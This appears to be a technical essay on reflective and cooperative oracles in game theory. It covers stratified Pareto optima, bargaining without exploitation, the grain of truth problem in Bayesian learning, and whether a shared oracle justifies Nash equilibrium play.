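With finitely many players, we can construct a stratified Pareto optimum one group at a time. Players who all depend on one another form a group, and at least one group depends on nobody outside it. We start with such a group, choose an outcome that is Pareto optimal for it among its consistent outcomes, and fix its members' behaviour. We then repeat this with a group that depends on nobody outside it except players whose behaviour is already fixed. In the jailer's case, we start with the prisoners and choose s = 1, which leaves nothing to decide for the jailer.

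The result is Pareto-optimal for all the players together because an improvement for a player must leave all the earlier groups' behaviour unchanged. Any such improvement would therefore be an ordinary Pareto improvement within the player's own group, and we chose that group's outcome so that no such improvement exists.

This method needs a group to start with, and *Stratified Pareto Optima* gives an example in which no such group exists. The example has infinitely many players, one for each integer. Each player's utility is the probability that it returns 1. If the player before it returns 1 with positive probability, it must return 1 with half that probability. Otherwise, it may return 1 with any probability.

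In a consistent outcome, either every player always returns 0, or there is a first player who sometimes returns 1 and each later player returns 1 half as often as the player before. Whoever that first player is, the player just before them could switch from never returning 1 to always returning 1. This wouldn't affect any earlier player, and the later players, who might lose, all depend on the player who gains. The switch is therefore a stratified improvement, so no outcome is optimal for everyone.

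The post therefore relaxes the requirement and defines an outcome as almost stratified Pareto optimal for a player if outcomes arbitrarily close to it are stratified Pareto optimal for that player. Suppose player −10 always returns 1 and everyone before it returns 0. Player 0 then returns 1 with probability 1/1024. It can't improve on this, because its probability must be half that of player −1, whose behaviour has to stay fixed. As we move the player that always returns 1 further back, the outcomes approach one in which everybody returns 0. That outcome is therefore almost stratified Pareto optimal for player 0, and by the same argument for every player.

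Calling this outcome almost optimal is odd, since every player would rather return 1. The post defends the definition by arguing that players have only roughly continuous access to one another's behaviour, so an objection to an outcome should also hold for outcomes very close to it.

Diffractor's existence theorem states that some reflective oracle is almost stratified Pareto optimal for all players. The same oracle is fully optimal for every player in a finite group whose dependencies lead only to other finite groups and eventually end, which covers ordinary games with finitely many players. The proof sketch first finds oracles that are almost optimal for each finite set of players, then uses compactness to show that a single oracle is almost optimal for all of these sets at once.

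### Which outcomes we can select

Diffractor also states, without proof, a theorem about particular games. Suppose finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, consult the oracle only about one another and always halt. Suppose also each player's probabilities vary continuously with those of the others. Then every consistent outcome arises under some reflective oracle, and every outcome that is Pareto optimal among the consistent ones arises under some cooperative oracle.

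Matching agents satisfy the continuity condition, but agents that choose a best response do not, because they switch abruptly from one action to the other at a tie. For these agents, Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved that each Nash equilibrium has a corresponding oracle, with no continuity condition. Diffractor was unsure whether the condition is necessary in general, but found an example of what can go wrong without it.

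In the example, program A flips a fair coin, and program B asks the oracle whether A returns 1 with probability greater than ½. If the answer is 0, B takes move 3. If it is 1, B asks again and takes move 1 if the second answer is 1 or move 2 if it is 0. The oracle may answer 1 with any probability x, so B takes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x.

With x = 1, B always takes move 1, and with x = ½, B takes moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. The average of these two mixtures is ⅝, ⅛ and ¼. No value of x produces it, because giving move 1 a probability of ⅝ requires x to be about 0.79, which gives move 2 a probability of about 0.17 instead of ⅛. B's permitted responses therefore don't form a convex set, which the fixed-point theorem used to find consistent strategies requires for each player. Adding the missing mixtures would make the set convex, but we may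 then get an outcome that no oracle can produce.

### What the choice of oracle cannot change

A cooperative oracle must still answer truthfully, and the programs still do whatever their code specifies. Garrabrant emphasises that the oracle uses Pareto optimality only to choose between outcomes that were already consistent. Two causal agents therefore still defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only consistent outcome. In the Stag Hunt, the same agents would hunt the stag. In Battle of the Sexes, the oracle could lead the players to either of the two equilibria in fixed actions, since both equilibria are Pareto optimal.

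Cooperation between matching agents is also fragile. Suppose player 1 matches player 2, while player 2 cooperates one percentage point less often than player 1, or not at all if player 1's probability is below 1%. Then the only consistent outcome is mutual defection. A matching agent also always cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets ⅔ when it could get 1 by defecting. Demski compares this weakness to cooperating with a rock engraved with "I cooperate".

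Diffractor adapts the matching rule to a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. The expected payoffs in the write-up fit a game in which swerving always pays 2, and going straight pays 3 if the other driver swerves and 0 if they crash. If both swerve with probability s, each gets 2s + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s² on average, which is highest at s = ⅚. Each agent matches the other's probability of going straight, but goes straight with certainty if the other swerves more than ⅚ of the time. Under a cooperative oracle, two of these agents swerve with probability ⅚ and get an average of 25/12 each, compared with 2 in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where they swerve with probability ⅔.

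However, the cutoff of ⅚ comes from solving this particular game. Best-responding is a single rule that applies to every game, but Diffractor found no comparable rule for agents that use a cooperative oracle.

### Dependency is read off the code

Garrabrant calls the definition of dependency "clunky" because it counts every query a program makes, even if the answer doesn't affect what the program does. Suppose prisoner 1's program also queries the jailer's program but discards the answer. Its behaviour is unchanged, but both prisoners now depend on the jailer, and the three form one group. An improvement for prisoner 1 must then leave the jailer no worse off, so every value of s is stratified Pareto optimal again. Anyone who can add a useless query to a program can therefore make any utility function influence the outcome.

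A commenter pointed this out, and Diffractor agreed and took it as a reason for programs to make only the queries they need. The commenter also suggested that a program could hide a dependency by simulating another player instead of asking the oracle about them. Players can't replace all their queries about one another this way, because they would be back to simulating one another endlessly.

Even an accurate reading of the code can give too much weight to a trivial connection. A commenter on *Stratified Pareto Optima* imagined that the jailer must give an extra 10⁻¹⁰ of utility to one of the prisoners and can choose which one. Everyone's utility now depends on everyone's actions, and if the jailer's interests are still exactly opposed to the prisoners', every common probability is optimal. The prisoners should clearly still ignore him. The person who replied agreed and said that the group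 had not worked out how to handle such cases.

### What each agent considers fair

The method also leaves open how the players should divide what they gain by cooperating. In *Nonexploited Bargaining*, each player specifies a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the procedure picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from the outcomes common to all the sets. Each set must come from a response rule that satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees that the sets overlap. If several Pareto-optimal outcomes remain, the procedure chooses among them arbitrarily. For example, if player 2 always cooperates and considers that fair, while player 1 objects only to cooperating more often than player 2, player 1 may end up cooperating with any probability.

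The approach formalises an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. He proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. In his example, each side gets 12 from a fair bargain and 8 without an agreement. An agent should refuse 11 for itself and 13 for the other, because accepting would reward the other for exaggerating its claims. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other, because the other would have got more from the fair bargain.

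This can preserve cooperation between agents that both want too much. In an example from *Nonexploited Bargaining*, converted to the payoffs used here, each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks it should get 0.7 and the other 0.6. A player that gets less than 0.7 accepts the outcome only if the other falls short of 0.6 by at least a tenth as much. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each a payoff u with u = 0.6 − 0.1(0.7 − u), so u is about 0.589, and each player cooperates about 77% of the time. Armstrong's agents that insist on 0.7 would defect and get ⅓.

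The rule in this example needs a further safeguard. Against an opponent that always defects, it would let a player cooperate up to about 33% of the time, leaving that player with a payoff of only 0.224. Yudkowsky's own formulation prevents this by adding that if bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than the Nash equilibrium only if its opponent does too.

Diffractor applies the idea to an Ultimatum Game over $100, with player A as the proposer and player B as the responder. If B thinks an even split is fair, B can reject an offer of x dollars, when x is below 50, with probability

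y(50 − x)/(100 − x), where y is between 1 and 2.

Suppose A thinks a 60/40 split is fair and offers B $40. With y = 1, B rejects with probability 10/60 = ⅙. A then expects ⅚ × $60 = $50, and B expects ⅚ × $40, or about $33.33. If B always refused an offer it considered unfair, both would get nothing.

In general, A's expected gain from offering $x, where x < 50, is 50 − (y − 1)(50 − x) dollars. With y = 1, this is $50 for every low offer, the same as A gets from an even split. To make the even split A's only best offer, B must set y above 1. If y is 1.5, for example, A's expected gain from offering $40 is only $45.

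This reasoning does not show that $50 is the right figure. B could use a similar formula built around $90, and a proposer who maximised expected money would then offer $90. But if A also insists on $90, both get nothing. A stricter demand therefore fails against more opponents, but a weaker one lets more of them take advantage of B. Diffractor considers the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains, a candidate for the fair point, but knows of no algorithm that would naturally arrive at it. Yudkowsky assumes that the fair point is given, and Garrabrant calls the problem of defining it wide open.

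### Reaching agreement by elimination

The existence proof for cooperative oracles does not tell players how to find a Pareto-optimal outcome. *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for doing so in a finite game, and credits the idea to earlier work at MIRI. The players choose rules for responding to one another's probabilities, subject to the conditions of Kakutani's theorem, and gradually eliminate outcomes:

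1. Divide the possible combinations of probabilities into small cells. Each player ranks the cells by its own utility at their midpoints, but always ranks a Pareto improvement higher.
2. In each round, assign the cells that have already been ruled out to players at random. Each player must choose a response rule that keeps its assigned cells ruled out, which means that it would refuse to play its part at any point in them.
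3. A player may also rule out new cells, starting with the one it likes least.
4. Repeat until only one cell remains.

We can try this on the Prisoner's Dilemma with four cells, based on whether each player cooperates more or less than half the time. At the cells' midpoints, each player gets 7/12 if both mostly cooperate and 5/12 if both mostly defect. If only one mostly cooperates, that player gets 1/4 and the other gets 3/4.

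Suppose each player first rules out the cell where it gets ¼, by mostly defecting whenever the other does. In the two remaining cells the players act alike, and both prefer the one where they mostly cooperate. Now suppose the random draw makes each player responsible for ruling out the cell that the other ruled out before. Each can do so by mostly cooperating whenever the other does. Player 1 can then respond to defection with cooperation, which rules out the cell where both mostly defect and leaves only the one where both mostly cooperate.

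Player 1 now mostly cooperates whatever player 2 does, so player 2 could get ¾ by mostly defecting. Only the rules of the procedure prevent this. The players reach a good outcome by following those rules, not by each choosing a best response.

The last cell is Pareto optimal among the cells, judged by their midpoints. If some other cell were a Pareto improvement on it, every player would have ranked that cell higher, so no player could have eliminated that cell before the last one. The procedure also can't get permanently stuck. If at least two cells remain, they differ in some player's part. Given a suitable assignment of the eliminated cells, some player can then eliminate its least favourite remaining cell by steering towards its own part of another remaining cell.

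A commenter pointed out that judging cells by their midpoints can miss Pareto improvements. Suppose the last cell gives three players utilities of 2, 2 and 3, while the midpoint of another cell gives them 100, 100 and 2.9999999. That midpoint isn't a Pareto improvement, because player 3 loses a tiny amount, but an outcome very close to it may give them 100, 100 and 3, which would be a Pareto improvement. Making the cells smaller doesn't guarantee that the problem goes away.

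In reply, the post's author proposed to prove only that no outcome makes every player better off by more than some small amount. That weaker guarantee would still allow the result of 2, 2 and 3, because player 3 gains nothing from the alternative.

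## Players who must learn one another's strategies

The equilibrium theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues covers games in which each player acts once and has access to all the other players' programs. Wyeth and colleagues first let the game continue for many rounds, and then also let the players start without knowing each other's strategies, so that they have to learn from what they see.

### Games with many rounds

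In each round of these games, all the players act at the same time. Each player then receives a reward between 0 and 1, and perhaps some other information. A player's history is the record of its own actions and everything it has seen, and a strategy gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Players maximise the expected sum of their rewards, with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward counts nine-tenths as much as the same reward one round earlier.

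From one player's point of view, the game and the other players form a single environment that responds to its actions. A program with a reflective oracle and the code for the game and the other strategies can estimate every probability in this environment to any desired accuracy. It can then estimate an action's long-run value by looking a fixed number of rounds ahead, assuming it takes the best action in each of those rounds, and ignoring later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards more than 50 rounds away carry about 0.5% of the total weight. Estimates can't settle exact ties, so the player chooses by asking the oracle about a comparison machine at the threshold ½, as in the one-shot case.

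Theorem 19 concerns any game that a probabilistic program can simulate. Every such game has a set of strategies that are optimal responses to one another and that programs can carry out with the oracle. The proof has three steps:

1. One algorithm takes programs for the game and for all n strategies, and builds a program for the environment that player i faces.
2. Another algorithm takes that environment and builds a program for an optimal strategy in it.
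3. By Kleene's second recursion theorem, we can write a program T that obtains its own code. Given a player's number i, T treats "T run on 1", …, "T run on n" as the n strategies, applies the two algorithms to them, and runs the resulting program for player i.

Player i's strategy is therefore an optimal response to the strategies the other players actually use. As in the one-shot case, the programs query the oracle about each other's code, so they don't loop forever.

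These strategies are optimal after every history, even one with probability zero, so they form a subgame perfect equilibrium, one that holds from any point the game could reach. This rules out empty threats, such as the one that supported the even split in the ultimatum game when the responder decided in advance whether to accept $2. Suppose the responder instead sees the proposer's request before answering. After a request for $8, accepting is worth $2 and refusing is worth nothing, so the comparison machine for that history returns 1 with probability (0.2 − 0 + 1)/2 = 0.6. Because this is above 1/2, the oracle's answer must lead the responder to accept, however unlikely the request was. The proposer therefore asks for $8 rather than $5.

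Since some reflective oracles are limit-computable, every computable game has limit-computable strategies of this kind.

### Learning to predict an opponent

Players usually don't have each other's programs. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied players who must learn each other's strategies from experience. The players repeat the same normal-form game forever. Each knows its own payoffs and sees what everyone did in each round. Each starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule, and maximises its expected discounted payoff given those beliefs. The players don't need to know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

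Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every event with positive probability under the players' actual strategies also has positive probability in each player's beliefs, then each player eventually predicts the future course of play accurately. Since each player also responds optimally to its predictions, play comes to resemble that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. The simplest way to meet the condition is for each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give the others' actual strategies positive probability.

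A player can learn its opponent's strategy even if it initially gives that strategy a small probability. Suppose a player is 99% sure that its opponent flips a fair coin to choose each move, and gives only 1% to the opponent's actual strategy, which is a fixed sequence of moves. A fair coin would produce the first ten moves with probability 1/1024, so after ten rounds the player gives the actual strategy a probability of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99/1024), or about 91%. After 20 rounds, the probability is more than 99.9%.

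If a player initially assigns a positive probability w to the opponent's actual strategy, the player's beliefs always give the observed history at least w times its true probability. An endless series of bad predictions would drive the ratio of these two probabilities to zero, so the predictions have to improve.

### The grain of truth problem

The condition is harder to meet than it looks. Players use strategies that are best responses to their beliefs, so those beliefs must give positive probability to best responses to beliefs of the same kind. Solving the grain of truth problem requires a broad class of strategies that contains a best response for any player whose beliefs cover the whole class.

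A single Nash equilibrium solves the problem trivially if every player is certain of it from the start, but then nobody has anything to learn. Kalai and Lehrer give a more interesting example, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with grim-trigger strategies. The strategy g_t cooperates until t rounds have passed or someone defects, and then defects forever. The strategy g_∞ never defects first.

Suppose each player believes that the other uses one of these strategies. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the set defects forever, so the best response is to do the same. Until then, a player only has to decide when, if ever, to defect first, and any choice gives another strategy in the set.

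For example, suppose the payoffs are those used earlier, the discount factor is 0.9, and a player is nearly certain that its opponent is either g_10 or g_∞. Let q be the probability of g_∞. Defecting in round 10, just before g_10 would, is worth 1 in that round and ⅓ in every later round, for a discounted total of 4. Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth about 3.37 + 3.3q, so the player cooperates if q is above about 0.19. If both players reason this way, they cooperate forever when q is above that threshold and defect from round 10 onward when it is below. These are ordinary causal agents, but they can sustain cooperation because defecting now causes the opponent to defect later.

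*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* points out, however, that adding tit-for-tat to the set breaks this property. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. A player who thinks its opponent probably plays tit-for-tat may do best to cooperate again after both have defected, and no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

We can't solve the problem with a prior that gives every possible strategy positive probability, because there are uncountably many. There are only countably many computable strategies, but a best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable. A Bayesian player usually has to be more powerful than the strategies it is uncertain about.

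### Two impossibility results

John Nachbar argued that in many games no plausible family of beliefs would contain the players' own best responses. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, illustrate his criticism with players who care only about the current round. Each believes that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. In Matching Pennies, suppose the players initially consider all values of this probability equally likely, and player 2 has played heads in six of the first ten rounds. Player 1 then predicts heads with probability 7/12, and so plays heads for certain. Player 2 usually has a strictly better action too. Each therefore expects random play from an opponent whose choice is in fact definite, and neither uses a strategy that the other considers possible.

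Nachbar also proved a general theorem for repeated games such as Matching Pennies. As Wyeth and colleagues describe it, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

- the players learn to predict each other;
- the class still contains a strategy after simple changes, such as swapping the names of the actions;
- for every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the first gives a probability above some fixed positive amount;
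- every player always has an approximately best response in the class.

Foster and Young's theorem makes no assumption about what the players believe or how they learn from past play. Before play begins, Foster and Young add a small random amount, drawn once from a continuous range, to each payoff in Matching Pennies, and tell each player only its own payoffs.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose player 1 predicts that player 2 will play heads with probability 0.6. If player 1 gets h for matching on heads, t for matching on tails and nothing otherwise, it is indifferent only if 0.6h = 0.4t. The prediction depends on the history and player 1's initial beliefs, but not on the values drawn for h and t, so the chance that they satisfy this equation is zero. There are only finitely many possible histories of each length, so with probability one neither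 player is ever indifferent. Both therefore choose a definite action in every round. If both also predicted well, the loser of the round would have predicted the loss and switched actions, so in every round at least one of them predicts badly.

Players who care about the future are harder to analyse, because they might use complicated strategies that are predictable and involve no randomness. Foster and Young show that if both players predicted well, they would at some point have to randomise for many rounds in a row, and that almost no payoffs allow this. If the random amounts added to the payoffs are small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

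An outside observer might not notice the failure. If each player in Matching Pennies best-responds to the past frequency of the other's moves, the long-run frequency of each move approaches one half, even though the players may never randomise.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with the class of all strategies that programs can carry out using one particular reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy, and it has the required property for three reasons.

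First, we can list all the strategies in this class. Some programs never produce an action after certain histories, but the oracle answers questions about them as if they chose each action with some probability. If we use those probabilities to define how each program plays, every program gives a complete strategy, so a list of all programs T_1, T_2, … covers the whole class. We can't list the ordinary computable strategies this way, because no algorithm can pick out exactly the programs that always produce an action.

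Second, the class contains a strategy ζ that mixes all the others (Theorem 20). For every strategy π in the class there is a positive number c such that, whatever the player observes, ζ gives every sequence of actions at least c times the probability that π gives it. If the weights in the mixture are computable and add up to 1, ζ can be the weighted average of all the strategies. Weights based on the simplicity of each program may add up to less than 1, and a program may only be able to approximate them from below. In that case, the program for ζ also needs the probability it has already given to the past actions, which it gets by querying the oracle about its own code.

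Third, the class contains an optimal strategy for any environment whose probabilities a program can estimate with the oracle (Theorem 18). An environment in which each opponent plays ζ meets this condition, so a player who models each opponent by ζ has a best response in the class. Since ζ gives some weight to every strategy in the class, it gives some weight to the best responses of opponents who reason the same way.

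This result withstands a diagonal argument. Let D be the strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about whether T_t would choose action 1 with probability greater than ½ after the current history, then chooses action 1 if the answer is no and the other action if it is yes. D is itself a program with oracle access, so it is on the list as some T_k. In round k, D's query is about itself, and like the liar machine, it chooses each action with probability ½.

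D is also why Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply. If T_t is deterministic, D is certain to take the other action in round t, so no deterministic strategy in the class can take only actions that D might take. The class therefore violates the third of Nachbar's conditions, though it can satisfy the rest.

### What the players converge to

Theorem 21 applies to any computable game repeated forever by players who know their own payoffs and see each other's actions. Suppose each player's belief about every opponent is ζ, and each player chooses from the class a strategy that is optimal given those beliefs. Then for every ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which play is always ε-like that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's expected utility is within ε of the best it could get against the others' strategies. "ε-like" means, roughly, that apart from events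 of small probability, the actual chances of what happens next are close to those in the equilibrium.

The theorem compares the course of play rather than the strategies because players may never learn how others would respond to moves that nobody makes. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player might cooperate forever because it wrongly believes that its opponent would punish a single defection forever. As long as neither player defects, they behave the same way as a pair who would carry out the punishment.

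The equilibrium is also one of the repeated game, which can have many. As the grim-trigger example illustrates, players can end up cooperating forever or defecting forever depending on their initial beliefs, and both outcomes are consistent with the theorem. Like Kalai and Lehrer's original result, the theorem guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. *Limits to rational learning* (Levy, 2015) took up the long-standing open question of whether play must come to resemble an exact equilibrium.

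*A Formal Solution*, the first version of this work, already contained the result on subgame perfect equilibria. It also claimed that convergence in repeated games followed directly from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, because its class of environments contained the grain of truth. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, say that it did not prove this or construct the class of strategies the argument needs. They also correct its claim that players must know the others are Bayesian. A player only needs beliefs that give the others' actual strategies positive probability, whatever the others' reasons for using them.

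### Repeated Matching Pennies

A Bayesian player never has to randomise, because some deterministic strategy is always optimal given its beliefs. Yet in repeated Matching Pennies with a discount factor close to 0, Theorem 21 implies that the players eventually choose heads and tails with nearly equal probability, much as in the one-shot game.

A simplified case, in which the players care only about the current round, shows how this can happen. Each player assigns probability w to the other's actual program and 1 − w to strategies that together give heads a probability of 0.7. If player 2's program plays heads with probability s, player 1 forecasts heads with probability ws + 0.7(1 − w).

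If w is 0.2, this forecast is at least 0.56 for every value of s, so at this stage player 1 plays heads for certain. Player 2 expects heads too, so it plays tails for certain.

If w is 0.8, the forecast is 0.8s + 0.14, which equals ½ when s is 0.45. If s were any higher, player 1 would always play heads. Player 2 would then forecast heads with probability 0.94 and always play tails, so s would be 0. If s were any lower, player 1 would always play tails, player 2 would forecast heads with probability 0.14 and always play heads, and s would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s must be 0.45. By the same reasoning, player 1 also plays heads with probability 0.45.

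| Probability w given to the other's actual program | Probability that player 1 plays heads | Probability that player 2 plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 0.496 | 0.496 |

As the players learn, the probabilities of their moves approach one half. As in the one-shot game, these probabilities come from the oracle's answers in a tie. The tie is exact because each player's forecast depends on the other's probabilities. In the full theory, the players may also look ahead, and the predictions of the other strategies change from round to round.

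Foster and Young's theorem rules out exact ties, but their proof depends on payoffs being drawn from a continuous range. Here the payoffs must be computable, and because there are only countably many computable numbers, each possible opponent, with its exact payoffs, can have positive probability. The oracle can then adjust the odds to make the players exactly indifferent. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle also influences the forecasts through its answers about programs that never produce an action.

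This reply is legitimate, but the convergence result still has a narrow scope. If nature drew the payoffs from a continuous range, they would be computable with probability zero, and Foster and Young's result would apply however small the range was. The convergence result also requires all the players to share one reflective oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues themselves find hard to justify.

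### When the game is unknown too

Bayesian players whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can still fail to converge if they also have to learn the rules of the game. *A Formal Solution* gives an example in which two players don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies, or even that there is another player. Player 1 repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and player 2 always plays heads. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing strategy.

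Neither player departs from its current strategy, because each starts out almost certain that doing so would bring a reward of 0 forever. A player who is already winning some rounds won't take that risk, so it never finds out that the belief is false. If the players knew the game, they would know that their rewards in each round depend only on the two actions in that round.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap by making players explore. A player using it draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its beliefs and draws again. Each period must cover most of the discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.9, covering 90% of it takes 22 rounds. Sooner or later, a player in the example would draw a hypothesis under which changing strategy is safe, try it, and find that it is safe.

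Each player's hypotheses cover every environment that a program can simulate with the oracle, including environments that contain other players of the same kind. If all the players use Thompson sampling with suitable priors, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1 over time. This holds in every computable game, including games that don't repeat the same round. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are also limit-computable.

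The drawback of this generality is that the players sometimes act against their own expected utility, because they may draw a hypothesis they consider very unlikely. The resulting equilibrium also need not be subgame perfect, because the players don't learn what would happen after histories they never reach.

The result also does not guarantee that the players do well overall, because it compares a player's strategy only with the best one available from the current history onwards. If the feared penalty were real, a player who triggered it while exploring would get nothing from then on. Its strategy would still count as a best response, because no other strategy could do better.

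## Does the theorem justify playing a Nash equilibrium?

The learning results, like the theorem for one-shot games, require all the players to share one reflective oracle, which limits what the work of Fallenstein and colleagues can justify. They present it as a foundation for classical game theory, which could mean either that an agent can treat other players as ordinary parts of its environment, or that rational players will reach a Nash equilibrium. Their proofs support the first claim well but the second much less, because much of what we might have credited to the players' rationality comes from the shared oracle.

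### Players without a special status

Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that the special treatment of players in classical game theory is not fundamental. Their evidence is that the agent's program is the same whether the world contains ten other agents or none.

Philosophers had already defended the idea that games need no extra decision rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Stalnaker, for whom the acts of other agents are, like natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". On his view, a player should decide what it believes about those acts and then maximise expected utility. This doesn't explain where the beliefs come from, and programs that tried to form them by simulating one another would never finish. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that all the players can predict one another correctly at once, even though each player's behaviour depends on its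 predictions.

They do this by changing the world as well as the players. They assume that a machine with access to the agent's own oracle could compute the laws of physics. In their cellular automaton, the rule that updates the grid may refer to the oracle. Players are then ordinary parts of the world, like rocks, but only in a world whose physics includes a device that no ordinary program can imitate. The proof still shows that the idea is consistent, which was in doubt.

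### Four assumptions

Theorem 4.1 guarantees an equilibrium only under these assumptions:

- All the agents consult the same reflective oracle. With different oracles, they can mispredict one another even if every answer they receive is correct.
- Each agent's world program contains the programs that the other agents actually run. Otherwise, the agent best-responds to opponents it isn't facing.
- Each agent maximises expected utility using causal counterfactuals. Two copies that used the counterfactual F(a, a) would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not an equilibrium.
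- Separate oracle calls are independent. Otherwise, the result may not be an equilibrium, as when both players in Matching Pennies receive the same random answer.

The assumption about programs is easy to overlook because it is part of the definition of W_i(a). Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to play an equilibrium strategy when strategies are private. In their example, a rock, paper, scissors player whose opponent has usually chosen rock might naturally choose paper instead of randomising.

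Suppose a win is worth 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and each agent's world program contains an opponent that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper is then worth ½ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.625, rock 0.5 and scissors 0.375, so both agents play paper. The oracle has answered all their queries correctly, but two players who always choose paper are not in equilibrium, because either would win by switching to scissors.

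The agents may disagree about other things, such as physics. Suppose each agent i has its own program F_i, based on its own view of physics, for working out what a list of actions would cause. If F_i receives the outputs of the other agents' real programs, the proof still works, and the agents play an equilibrium of the game in which player i's payoffs come from F_i.

### Two agents with different oracles

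In a coordination game, two players each choose action 0 or action 1, and each gets 1 if their actions match and 0 if they differ. Player 1 wants to match, as in Matching Pennies, but here player 2 does too. So E_1 returns 1 exactly as often as player 2 chooses action 1, and E_2 returns 1 exactly as often as player 1 chooses action 1. The game has three equilibria: both players always choose 1, both always choose 0, or each chooses at random with even odds.

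The converse of the Nash theorem implies that there is a reflective oracle X under which both players choose 1, and another, Y, under which both choose 0. Suppose player 1's program calls X and player 2's program calls Y.

1. Player 1 asks X about E_1. X has to be right about what E_1 does when it runs with X. In such a run, player 2's program also calls X, and so returns 1. E_1 therefore always returns 1, X answers 1, and player 1 chooses action 1.
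2. Player 2 asks Y about E_2. When E_2 runs with Y, player 1's program also calls Y, and so returns 0. E_2 therefore never returns 1, Y answers 0, and player 2 chooses action 0.

Their actions differ, so both get nothing. If they had flipped coins, they would have matched half the time. Neither oracle gave a false answer, and neither agent made a mistake in maximising its utility. Each agent correctly predicted what its opponent's code would do with the agent's own oracle, but the opponent was using a different one.

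Player 1 couldn't have found the problem by checking its model. The requirement that W() = W_A(A()) holds when every program runs with X, since both sides then give a match. The error appears only when we compare the model with the real outcome.

Each oracle could select any of the three equilibria, so there are nine combinations. The players end up in equilibrium in only three of them. In two others they never match, and in the remaining four one player randomises while the other doesn't, so they match half the time. Likewise, in the Stag Hunt, a hunter whose oracle selects the stag may be paired with one whose oracle selects the hare, and the first then gets 0 while the second gets 3.

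In some games, agents can use different oracles and still play a Nash equilibrium. An agent with a private oracle plays its part in the equilibrium that would result if everyone used that oracle. If the game has only one equilibrium, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents' strategies together form that equilibrium. They also form an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, because any combination of equilibrium strategies in such a game is itself an equilibrium. The shared oracle therefore matters most in games where the players would have to agree on an equilibrium.

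Keeping two oracles and requiring each to be correct about machines that use the other is the assumption of a shared oracle in another form. Wyeth and colleagues mention this requirement when they discuss players with different sets of actions, since separate oracles would have to answer queries about each other consistently. In the coordination game, let x be the probability that X answers 1 about E_1, and y the probability that Y answers 1 about E_2. E_1 now returns 1 with probability y, and E_2 with probability x. Both oracles are correct only if x and y are both 0, both ½ or both 1, so they behave like a single shared oracle.

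### What rationality alone implies

A player who doesn't know which oracle the other uses faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 70% chance that player 2 will choose action 1, while player 2 thinks there is a 60% chance that player 1 will choose action 0. Player 1 then chooses 1 and player 2 chooses 0, so they fail to match. Both acted rationally, and each may have been certain that the other was rational.

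Bernheim (1984) argued in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* that rationality alone does not require a player to choose a Nash equilibrium strategy. He used the concept of rationalizability, as did Pearce (1984) in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, which studied what we can infer about a game from the players' rationality and information. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players. That belief may give probability only to strategies that are themselves best responses to beliefs of the same kind, and so on without end. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* describes rationalizability as what follows if the structure of the game and the players' rationality, "and nothing more", are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

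In a two-player game, we can find the rationalizable actions by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions. An action is strictly dominated if some alternative does better whatever the other player does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example.

| | Bob plays l | Bob plays c | Bob plays r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays t** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays m** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
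| **Ann plays b** | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

Action r always pays Bob nothing, while l pays him at least 1, so we delete r. With r gone, b always pays Ann nothing, while t pays her 3 against l and 1 against c, so we delete b too. We can't delete anything else. Ann may therefore play t because she expects l, while Bob plays c because he expects m. Each gets 1, although each would get 3 if they played t and l, or m and c.

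In the coordination game we can't delete any action, so all four combinations are possible. Even with common belief in rationality, player 1 can expect action 1 while player 2 expects action 0. The table compares three games between causal agents.

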